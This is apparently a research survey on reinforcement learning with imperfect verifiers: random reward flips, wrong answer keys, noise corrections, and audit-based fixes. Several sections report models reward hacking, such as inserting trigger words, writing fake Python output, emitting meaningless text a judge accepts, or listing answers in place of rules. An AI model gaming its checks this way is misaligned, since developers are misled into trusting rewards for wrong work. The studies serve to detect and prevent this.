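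Flipping rewards separately also creates differences between responses that should have equal rewards. If all 16 responses are correct, reversing the whole group leaves every reward equal and every advantage at zero. If each reward instead has a separate 10% chance of being flipped, at least one of the 16 responses is marked wrong about 81% of the time. When exactly one is marked wrong, that correct response gets an advantage of −3.87. Such errors cancel on average, but they make the updates noisier.

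### Wrong answer keys

Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips each time a problem came up. With 48 problems per step, each of the 374 problems came up about 33 times in 260 steps. At 20% noise, a typical problem had reversed verdicts about seven times and correct ones about 26 times, whereas an error in the answer key would produce the same wrong verdicts all 33 times.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported that even wrong answer keys did little harm. When they used Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own wrong answers as keys, accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5% of the accuracy from training on correct keys. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of these supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise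 an equivalent form.

Zhu and Kang then filtered the data using GPT-5 models and manual checks, removing 16.4% of it. If the true share of correct answers were 16.4%, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more only about 1% of the time, so the filter may have missed some correct answers. But a final check of 100 of the filter's judgements found no errors.

When trained with the 12,769 remaining wrong answer keys, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct keys, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box. As the share of wrong keys rose from 10% to 100%, the average drop in score grew from 1.5 to 9.8 points, and Zhu and Kang found no harmless share.

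A wrong answer key makes the verifier reject every correct response, so the false negative rate for that problem is 100% and J equals minus the false positive rate. J is negative if the model sometimes gives the answer in the key. These keys were mistakes the model had made and easily repeated, and its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct keys.

Even so, single-attempt accuracy did not fall below its level before training. A response had to be in the right format to earn the reward, and learning the format probably offset some of the harm. But when the model had several attempts at each problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than before training.

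Real mistakes by human annotators did similar harm. Zhu and Kang examined 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original tasks than on the corrected ones.

Zhu and Kang describe earlier findings of robustness as invalid. That is justified for results that relied on mislabelled "wrong" answers, but Lv and colleagues' random flips don't have this flaw. Zhu and Kang object to those flips because a rule-based verifier usually gives the same verdict every time. This limits how far the result applies in practice but doesn't invalidate it. As Gupta and Joshi conclude, the two experiments tested different kinds of error.

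### Base models, clipping and training budget

*Noise-corrected GRPO* reports much larger losses from random flips on single responses. Most of its experiments use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows some of the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the harder MATH set. The last column shows results with a correction explained below.

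| Model and task | False positives / negatives | Accuracy without noise | With noise | With noise and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10% / 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 40% / 50% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10% / 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 40% / 50% | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 30% / 40% | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
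| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30% / 40% | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

Noise tolerance clearly depends on the base model. At the same error rates, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B lost 27, which doesn't fit the idea that Llama models are fragile and Qwen models are robust. Weaker reasoning doesn't explain the gap, since the two models were almost equally accurate without noise.

Lv et al. and Plesner et al. used clipping to limit each update, but these runs did not. In a short test with Llama-3.2-1B, adding PPO's usual clipping raised accuracy under noise by 5.7 to 6.8 points, but much tighter clipping lowered it. The test had no noise-free runs, so clipping may help just as much when the rewards are correct.

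These runs also used a KL penalty with β = 0.01. Noise lowers the final accuracy under such a penalty, but the effect should be small at this strength. In Dr. GRPO, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(J/β). Even with J = 0.1, this factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which would raise an accuracy of 1% to 99.6%.

A limited training budget seems a better explanation. The runs lasted only ten passes through the data. With J = 0.1, the average push towards correct answers is a tenth of its normal size, while the random variation remains. Longer runs without the penalty would show how much of the loss is due to slower learning.

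### Gains from rewards that ignore correctness

Some models improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness, which makes it harder to claim that training is robust to noise. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that such gains do not carry over to Llama or OLMo models, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found them for a Llama model on only two kinds of task. The cause is disputed. One explanation is that clipping amplifies behaviors the model already has, and another is that its training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%.

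The same caution applies to Lv and colleagues' results. In another run, they rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for phrases such as "First I need to" without checking any answers. The model peaked at 70.21% before its responses grew too long to finish. Most of its rise from 5% therefore required no information about correctness. The peak was 5.6 points higher with correct rewards, and only 1.8 points higher with 40% of rewards flipped.

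### Correcting with estimated error rates

*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) proposes two corrections. One, the backward correction, is the surrogate reward described earlier, which needs both error rates.

The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. If that rate is 20%, one can multiply the update for each accepted response by 0.2 and for each rejected one by −0.8. With a false positive rate of 10%, the average weights are

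correct response: 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

wrong response: 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7

The second average is −J. Pushing wrong responses down by J has the same average effect as pushing correct ones up by J, so the update points in the right direction.

According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the responses that a rule-based checker rejects to a small verifier model. Suppose the checker accepts 300 of 1,000 responses, and the verifier model finds that seven of the 70 rejected responses it checks are correct. Then about 70 of the 700 rejected responses are correct. If all 300 accepted responses are also correct, the false negative rate is 70/370, or about 19%. When the checker's false negatives depended on answer format, training scored 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers,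 the corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates before training how often a reward model accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones. It sets aside 20% of the data and spoils half of the correct answers, for example by changing numbers or adding bugs to code. It then counts the reward model's errors on each half. One mathematics reward model accepted 2% of the spoiled answers and rejected 39% of the correct ones. Spoiled answers may be easier or harder to recognise than the mistakes a language model makes by itself, which is a weakness of this method.

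With two such reward models, the correction raised Dr. GRPO's accuracy on GSM8K by 2.3 to 6.7 points. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of the spoiled solutions, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

### When correction only changes the learning rate

Subtracting the group's mean removes much of what the correction does. If the error rates are the same for every prompt, the surrogate reward is r̂ᵢ = (rᵢ − false positive rate) / J, and therefore

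r̂ᵢ − mean(r̂) = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / J

The false positive rate cancels, and every advantage becomes 1/J times as large. With plain gradient steps and no KL penalty, the backward correction in Dr. GRPO is therefore exactly equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1/J. When J is 0.5, a developer could double the learning rate instead of estimating the error rates. If the estimate of J is wrong but has the right sign, the error changes only the step size.

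The forward weights are the observed reward minus a constant (1 − 0.8 and 0 − 0.8 in the example). Subtracting the group's mean would remove this constant, so the correction would have no effect.

In ordinary GRPO, the backward correction doesn't even change the learning rate when J is positive. Dividing all rewards by J also divides their standard deviation by J, so the advantages stay the same. If J is negative, every advantage changes sign, which no positive learning rate could achieve. Cai and colleagues keep their corrections from cancelling out by applying them after normalisation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* instead divides by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation.

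This estimate changes how much weight each group gets relative to the others. With groups of five responses, a 20% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate, the method multiplies the usual GRPO advantages by 1.3 to 1.4 when the verifier accepts two, three or four responses, and by 2.2 when it accepts only one. But a single accepted response is often a false positive, since five wrong responses produce exactly one acceptance 41% of the time.

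**KL penalty and optimiser.** Dividing the reward by J while leaving the penalty alone has the same effect as raising the learning rate and reducing β to J × β. This can change the final model, but a developer could also reduce β directly. *Noise-corrected GRPO* uses AdamW, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so multiplying the whole gradient by a constant has almost no effect. The correction therefore mainly weakens the KL penalty.

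PPO-style clipping depends on how far a response's probability has moved and on the sign of its advantage. Multiplying all advantages by 1/J changes neither directly, so it is still equivalent to raising the learning rate. Adding a constant after normalisation, however, can change an advantage's sign, and the constant's effect no longer averages to zero once clipping removes some of the terms.

If J is 0.8 on one prompt and 0.2 on another, dividing by each prompt's own J quadruples the second prompt's weight relative to the first, which no single learning rate can do. *Noise-corrected GRPO* allows noise rates to vary by prompt in its theory, but its experiments use one pair of rates for all prompts, which leaves the relative weights in Dr. GRPO unchanged.

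### Where the reported gains come from

One comparison in *Noise-corrected GRPO* shows how much accuracy can vary for reasons other than noise correction. Some of the ordinary GRPO runs correct the rewards and then divide by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards, which by the paper's own algebra is the same as no correction. Yet with one reward model, accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 76.5% for the uncorrected run. The paper takes the drop as evidence that correcting the mean alone is harmful, but variation between runs is a likelier explanation. The full correction gained 2.7 and 2.8 points with the two reward models, less than this 3.7-point gap.

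Chance doesn't explain everything, though, because with Dr. GRPO the corrected run did better in all 22 main comparisons. With Llama-3.2-1B at the lower noise levels, it also beat training on perfect rewards, by 5.4 points in the example above. Removing the bias from a noisy reward shouldn't make it better than a noise-free one. *Noise-corrected GRPO* suggests that the correction also acts as regularisation, but a change in the effective training settings could have the same effect. An uncorrected run with a higher learning rate and a weaker KL penalty would test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

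Correction has worked less well against wrong answer keys. When half the keys were wrong, Zhu and Kang found that forward correction with the true noise rates did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO. Models trained with it on the uncorrected BIRD tasks scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on the corrected tasks. A possible explanation from the algebra is that J is positive for problems with correct keys and zero or negative for the rest, and one pair of error rates can't reverse the updates for the second group alone. Doing that would require knowing which keys are wrong, and a developer who knew that could remove them.

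## Errors a language model can learn to trigger

Training can change how a model writes its responses, so when a verifier's mistakes depend on the response, training can make those mistakes more common or eliminate them. It can't change which questions have wrong answer keys. Egashira and colleagues studied response-dependent mistakes by adding them to a verifier that otherwise made none.

### Planted errors

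Egashira and colleagues used sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, generated by the Reasoning Gym library. A program can check these sums exactly, so the researchers could track both the true and the observed reward throughout training. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new problems and four responses per problem.

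Each run added one kind of error to the checker. The table shows accuracy on 500 further problems after training. Accuracy before training was 20.6% for Qwen and 16.2% for OLMo.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts wrong answers at random, 50% of the time | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers at random, 50% of the time | 84.1% | 80.0% |
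| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into three types. In a delay, the true reward rises more slowly but ends up near the level reached with error-free training. In a plateau, it stops rising well below that level, and in a collapse, it falls.

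They classify the random flips as errors that only delay learning. That is a favorable reading of the result for OLMo with 50% false negatives, which was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps.

Systematic false negatives also only delayed learning, because a model can learn to avoid them. In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Almost no correct response earned a reward at first, yet both models learned. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. But a model can't avoid the error if the checker rejects every answer to a certain kind of question, so it learns nothing from those questions.

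Accepting near misses caused performance to plateau. The false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, after which almost every response earned the same reward and the model could learn little more. Widening the tolerance from 10% to 100% of the correct answer lowered performance by only another two to four points.

Accuracy ended lower when the checker accepted near misses only above the correct answer, or only below it, than when it accepted them on both sides. The drop was larger for OLMo. This happened even though halving the accepted range reduced the number of false positives at the start. A plausible reason is that the correct answer then lies at the edge of the accepted range instead of in the middle. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and the model's answers scatter by about 3 either way. If the checker accepts everything from 90 to 110, aiming at 100 is safe. If it accepts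 only 100 to 110, aiming at 100 fails about half the time, and answers aimed at 105 are accepted more often.

### What comes with the trigger

A trigger is the feature of a response that makes the verifier err. The two trigger words had very different effects because of what the models wrote along with them. When the trigger was "Certainly", they started with the word and then mostly solved the problem as usual. When it was "python", they wrote Python code and made up its output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one response gave −033.054.

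The "Certainly" plateau mainly reflects lost reliability. Given 16 attempts at each problem, Qwen solved 90.0% of them after training with "Certainly", 91.0% after error-free training, and 4.0% after training with "python".

To measure what comes with a trigger, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage:

C(t) = average of A* over the responses that contain trigger t

Here A* is the advantage a response would get from a perfect verifier. C(t) is positive if responses with the trigger are better than others in their group, and negative if they are worse.

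Take the earlier group of eight responses, two of them correct, where a perfect verifier gives correct responses +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. Word A appears in one correct and one wrong response, and word B appears in two wrong ones. Now let the verifier also accept every response that contains the word:

| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional advantage | (1.73 − 0.58) / 2 = +0.58 | −0.58 |
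| Responses accepted | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Advantage of each accepted response | +1.29 | +1.00 |
| Accuracy among responses with the word | 50% | 0% |

The flawed verifier reinforces both words. If the model ends up writing only responses like its existing ones that contain one of these words, its accuracy rises from 25% to a plateau of 50% with word A and collapses to 0% with word B.

The outcome also depends on how common the trigger is at the start. Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. They describe four of these runs in detail:

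| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread even when they were rarer, because they appeared alongside correct answers, and they led to plateaus. Among phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the more common ones took over and caused collapse. With "reason step by", for example, the model repeated the prompt instead of answering. The rarer phrases with a negative advantage disappeared and did no harm.

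The four examples don't fit Gupta and Joshi's summary that harm follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. The product is −0.017 for the phrase that caused collapse, −0.008 for the harmless phrase, and positive for the two phrases that caused plateaus. It seems better to treat the two numbers separately. Together they determine whether the phrase spreads, and if it does, the sign of the conditional advantage indicates whether to expect a plateau or a collapse.

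### Triggers that work only some of the time

Egashira and colleagues also tested triggers that worked only some of the time. When the checker accepted 80% of wrong responses containing "python", training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's true reward fell at first and began to recover after about step 100. When the checker accepted 50% of them, neither model exploited the error, and training was almost normal.

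Conditional advantage is calculated from the true rewards and doesn't depend on how often the verifier accepts the trigger. A conditional advantage that is too low therefore can't be the reason for the result at 50%, although Gupta and Joshi give that explanation.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives a rule that explains it better: a pattern becomes more common only while the verifier accepts it more often than the average response in its group. Suppose responses containing the word "python" are always wrong but pass half the time. They have an advantage while the model solves 20% of problems, but lose it once ordinary responses are correct half the time. If they passed 80% of the time, they would keep the advantage until ordinary accuracy reached 80%, which would give the pattern much longer to spread, and if they always passed, they would never lose the advantage.

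The word "Certainly" does less damage if it makes the checker accept wrong responses only some of the time, for a related reason. Once every response contains the word, a checker that accepts half of the wrong responses makes random errors with J = 0.5, so learning continues.

### Why the starting error rate misleads

The sign of J determines whether a model learns when the errors are random flips, but J at the start of training is a poor guide when the model can trigger the errors, because the model changes J as it trains. The checker that rejected English began with a J barely above zero, and both models still learned. A checker that accepts a rare word begins with a J near 1, but J can fall if the model learns to use that word.

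Even the final J doesn't distinguish between the outcomes, because it is 0 for any word that every response contains, whether that word is "Certainly" or "python".

Responses that contain the trigger are like the shower in the CRMDP, and the starting error rate measures only how often the untrained agent goes there.

The harm an error does depends on the model as well as the checker. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so the error triggered by that word did it no harm. But its accuracy collapsed at most tolerances when the checker accepted near misses, an error that had made the base models plateau. Errors can also interact. One checker rejected answers in English and accepted those containing "Certainly", with rejection taking priority. Qwen answered in Chinese without needing the word, and its learning was only delayed, while OLMo's accuracy collapsed.

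The main pattern itself is fairly robust. It held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

Occasional access to an exact checker helped more with plateaus than with collapse. Using it on one step in ten turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed checker then gave every response the same reward, so the model learned only from the steps that used the exact checker.

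### Verifiers with flaws of their own

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a flaw that nobody deliberately put in the checker. Each logic problem describes several trains, including which ones go east, and the model must find a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker tests only whether the model's answer gives the right direction for the trains in the problem, so a plain list of the eastbound trains also passes.

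Helff and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B against this checker and, in a second run, against a stricter one that renames the trains before testing the answer. Renaming makes a list of names fail but doesn't affect a real rule. With the original checker as the reward, the observed reward and the stricter score rose together until about step 250. The observed reward then kept climbing while the stricter score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the stricter checker as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

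In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, using a rule-based checker and a small language model as a judge to review the answers the rules rejected. With an off-the-shelf judge, average accuracy over six benchmarks peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for rules alone. They then fine-tuned the judge, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of responses. When they trained with the fine-tuned judge, the training reward jumped at around iteration 450, while the reward assigned by GPT-4o, a stronger model they used as a reference, later fell steeply. The Qwen model had begun to submit meaningless text that the judge accepted, and training eventually collapsed.

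The fixed test set contained ordinary attempts at the problems, so the judge's score on it gave little information about the responses the model shifted to later. In another run, a judge that gave a verdict without written reasoning showed no such divergence.

Whether a model finds a flaw depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment with a different judge in which five of ten runs collapsed, although the ten differed only in their random seed.

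### Leaky tests that did little harm

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found a natural flaw that training did not amplify. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 of these problems, using either the original tests or about 100 tests per problem as the reward, with five runs of 400 steps for each.

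The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the larger test set, but models trained with the larger set scored only 0.20 points higher on held-out problems (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). The share of wrong programs among the accepted ones did not grow. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other model families and extended it to 800 steps, and again found no growth, although a modest increase could easily have gone undetected in one family.

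Part of the explanation is that many of the programs counted as wrong were correct. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that were accepted in the Qwen runs but failed the larger test set, and found real bugs in only about 48%. In many of the other cases, the larger test set was at fault.

The real bugs also gave the models little to learn. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, and on the problem with the most faulty programs, all 55 were different. A bug that passes one problem's tests usually doesn't help on another, whereas "Certainly" works on every problem. Unlike a wrong answer key, the tests also accept correct programs, so solving the problem properly earns the same reward.

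The result applies to small models and short training runs. With five runs per version, Zhang could not reliably detect differences of about 0.2 to 1.5 points.

### Predicting which errors a model will exploit

Egashira and colleagues conclude that average error rates can't predict the outcome. Two later studies make predictions from more specific measurements.

Lyu and colleagues predict which pattern a model will exploit first from the pattern's exposure, which is how often the untrained model produces it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Their small Qwen model almost never produced the 14 patterns they studied, such as empty answers and bare claims of correctness, so they first fine-tuned it to produce each one occasionally. They then trained it against seven judges. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited a flaw, it started with the pattern that had the highest exposure.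 In six of those runs, the judge accepted a different pattern more often. In one later test, the judge accepted one pattern 61% of the time and another 90% of the time. The model produced the 61% pattern far more often and exploited it first.

All 12 runs used hard problems. The exploitable judges accepted about 20% of responses to these problems early in training, so an accepted response got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted more than 60%, so the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8, and honest answers passed more often than most of the patterns did. Helff and colleagues saw something similar in released models, where 458 of 498 shortcuts occurred in the harder half of the problems.

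In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) instead predict the type of outcome. In their task, a model explains why a security policy allowed or blocked a request, and a program can work out exactly which reasons mattered. Before training, they measure how often a flawed verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, and whether it scores explanations too high or too low on average. One verifier checked only whether the cited reasons were sufficient. It preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time and scored too high on average. The model trained against it padded its explanations with irrelevant reasons, and its true score fell from 0.73 to about 0.65, while training on the exact reward raised it to 0.87. Verifiers that scored too high or too low on average but mostly ranked explanations correctly did little or no harm.

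They saw the same types of outcome when they repeated the work with other software and another model, but the damage from the padding verifier shrank from about 0.22 to between 0.02 and 0.10, and they could not explain why. Both methods also require someone to have thought of the flaw beforehand. Lyu and colleagues tested a list of known patterns, and Arunkumar and colleagues had already included padded explanations among those they used to measure their verifiers.

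## What training records cannot reveal and what audits add

Both prediction methods need a list of suspected flaws. Moya and colleagues proved that training records alone can't guarantee that a developer will notice a flaw nobody suspected, even though they contain every prompt, response and verdict. They also designed a correction that uses audits, which check whether an accepted response is actually correct.

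### Correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses

Their model sorts responses into three groups: correct responses, accepted errors (wrong responses that the verifier accepts) and rejected responses. The verifier never changes and never rejects a correct response. Training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance probability in infinitely small steps.

Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The probability of a correct response is then p(1 − q). Training increases p, but the reward is the same for both kinds of accepted response, so q can go either way. If p rises from 50% to 90% while q rises from 40% to 70%, correctness falls from 30% to 27%. Correctness falls whenever

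p × rate of change of q > (1 − q) × rate of change of p

### When the share of errors grows

Let p_G, p_H and p_N be the probabilities of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses, and let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of their logarithms. The gradient of p_G is then p_G × s_G, and the same holds for p_H and p_N.

1. The gradient of acceptance is g = p_G s_G + p_H s_H = p × [(1 − q) s_G + q s_H].
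2. The three probabilities sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and g is also equal to −(1 − p) s_N.
3. Multiplying the first expression for g by 1 − p and the other by p, then adding them, gives g = p(1 − p) × [(1 − q) s_G + q s_H − s_N].
4. The share q grows when log(p_H / p_G) grows. The gradient of that logarithm is s_H − s_G, and training moves the parameters along g, so its rate of change is (s_H − s_G) · g.

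Substituting g shows that q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the term that contains q "hack bias". It is never negative, and it rises with q because accepted errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share. The other term, "correctness-to-hack leakage", is positive if updates that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. If leakage is negative enough to outweigh the hack bias, q shrinks.

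In the smallest example, the model has one response of each kind and a separate adjustable score for each. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The leakage is then −1 and ‖s_H − s_G‖² is 2, so the condition becomes 2q − 1 > 0. The share of errors grows if the accepted error is more common than the correct response. The table follows exact gradient training from a start where it is:

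| Correct | Accepted error | Rejected | Share of accepted responses that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 60% |
| 28.1% | 56.3% | 15.6% | 67% |
| 25.8% | 68.7% | 5.5% | 73% |
| 18.5% | 80.2% | 1.3% | 81% |
| 11.5% | 88.2% | 0.3% | 88% |

Correctness rises until about 85% of responses pass, then falls towards zero. A developer who stopped checking after the second row would have seen only improvement. Moya and colleagues caution that the example illustrates one mechanism and that neural networks may not follow it.

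When responses share parameters, the rejected ones also affect how correctness changes during training. Moya and colleagues simulated a bandit in which two thirds of responses were accepted at the start and 30% of those were wrong, which gave a hack bias of 1.2. Three runs started with identical error rates and differed only in the features of the rejected responses, which set the leakage to +1, −1 or −3. Correctness soon declined with a leakage of +1, declined later with −1, and kept rising with −3.

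### One record, many possible truths

Moya and colleagues define the training record to include the prompts, responses and verdicts, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients. It excludes only further information about correctness. Because the verifier never rejects a correct response, every rejected response must be wrong, but any accepted response could be right or wrong.

Imagine two training runs that differ only in which accepted responses are truly correct. They start from the same model and use the same random choices. Both draw the same prompt and response, receive the same verdict and make the same update, so they also draw the same response at the next step. Their records never diverge. This has three consequences:

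1. No monitor that uses only the record can reliably detect accepted errors. Suppose every accepted response is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. The monitor raises an alarm equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.
2. No such monitor can reliably identify the errors, even if it knows that some exist. Take one assignment of correctness and swap right and wrong for every accepted response. Any judgement that is right under one assignment is wrong under the other, so the two error probabilities add up to 1 and at least one of them is ½ or more.
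3. No controller that uses only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. An update that removes errors under one assignment removes correct responses under the swapped one.

With the labels of its first two columns swapped, the table above describes a success in which correctness rises from 30% to 88%.

The argument uses the same logic as the mirrored environments in the no-free-lunch proof. If there are no false negatives, every rejected response is wrong, but two environments can still produce the same training records and differ in which accepted responses are correct.

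Penalties on the policy have the same limit if they use no other information about correctness. A KL penalty restricts how far the probability of accepted errors can move from its value under the reference model, but not in which direction. If training starts from the reference model and half its responses pass, the bound from Moya and colleagues guarantees a change of at most 10 percentage points only when β is at least 25. *Noise-corrected GRPO* used 0.01. If the model has become more accurate than the reference, pulling it back can increase errors.

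### How far the limits reach

The swapped assignment is often absurd. For a set of sums, it would count the correct totals as wrong and the wrong totals that the verifier accepted as correct, so any monitor that can add would reject it. Moya and colleagues acknowledge this. Their results rule out a guarantee that covers every assignment compatible with the verifier, but a monitor that knows something about a particular task may still succeed on it.

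The training record includes the text of each response, but the proof allows any accepted text to be correct. A monitor that judges responses independently therefore adds information from outside the record. GPT-4o could mark down the meaningless text that Huang and colleagues' judge accepted because it applied a separate standard for a good answer. A second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the verifier.

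Outside information can also be a simple fact about the task, like the one Helff and colleagues' stricter checker uses. Xin tests checkers with answers known to be correct, so any rejection is a false negative, and no human or stronger model has to confirm it. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

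Even reading a reward curve involves such assumptions. A sudden jump in reward may come from an exploit or a real breakthrough, and a developer who treats it as a warning is relying on experience of how quickly models usually learn.

### The projected audit correction

An audit rules out every assignment that mislabels the audited response, but by itself it gives no information about other responses. It helps with those only if something connects them to the audited one. In the method from Moya and colleagues, the model's shared parameters provide that connection, so reducing the errors that audits find may also reduce similar errors that they miss.

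Let h be the gradient of the probability of accepted errors, estimated from audits. Subtracting h from the update makes these errors less likely, but it can also suppress correct responses. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of h that points along the acceptance gradient g:

h⊥ = h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) × g

update = g − λ × h⊥

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Because h⊥ is perpendicular to g, the correction doesn't change how fast acceptance grows at that moment. Any reduction in accepted errors therefore appears as an equal gain in correct responses.

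The next table shows the rates of change at the start of the three-response example, with λ = 3:

| Update | Correct | Accepted error | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward only | +0.032 | +0.063 | +0.095 |
| With unprojected correction | +0.054 | −0.148 | −0.094 |
| With projected correction | +0.117 | −0.022 | +0.095 |

A weaker projected correction may reduce the share of errors without reducing the probability of an accepted error. In this example, the share falls once λ exceeds about 0.2, but the probability falls only once λ exceeds about 2.2.

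The theorem also bounds the share over a period of training:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) × q(0) + (D / 4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

Here D is an upper bound on (s_H − s_G) · g, the pressure towards errors, and κ is a lower bound on the strength of the correction relative to q. The effect of the starting share fades, and the remainder depends on how strongly the verifier's reward keeps favouring errors.

These guarantees rest on the strong assumption that the audits cover every accepted error the model has any chance of producing. A developer with labels this complete could simply train on the true reward, which is what the unprojected correction does when λ = 1. Partial coverage can work if the audited errors push the parameters in a similar direction to the unaudited ones, but this similarity may not last as the model changes.

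The gradients must also be exact, but real training estimates them from samples and rescales them with an optimiser. If the verifier rejects some correct answers, the model may stop giving them, so total correctness can fall even as accepted errors fall.

The assumption about κ is also restrictive. In the three-response example, the gradient of the errors' probability shrinks as errors become rare, so κ cannot exceed 2q, and no fixed κ works all the way down to q = 0. The bound can therefore describe an early fall in the share of errors but not their disappearance.

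### The language-model experiment

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model. Each prompt gives six digits and a rule for replacing them, such as 1 → 21 and 2 → 12. A response is correct if all 12 digits of its final answer are right, but the verifier checks only the last two. The prompt also contains a hint in which only the last two digits are right, so copying the hint produces a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

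The model first learned from demonstrations of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. It then trained for 20 rounds with 16 responses per round and no KL penalty. The table gives averages over five runs on test prompts:

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
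| Projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Unprojected correction, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run, and auditing all of them took 293. The method chose responses at random and multiplied the contribution of each error it found by four, so the estimated gradient was still correct on average. No type of error was permanently hidden from the audits.

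The projection helped the model learn sooner but did not improve the final result. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

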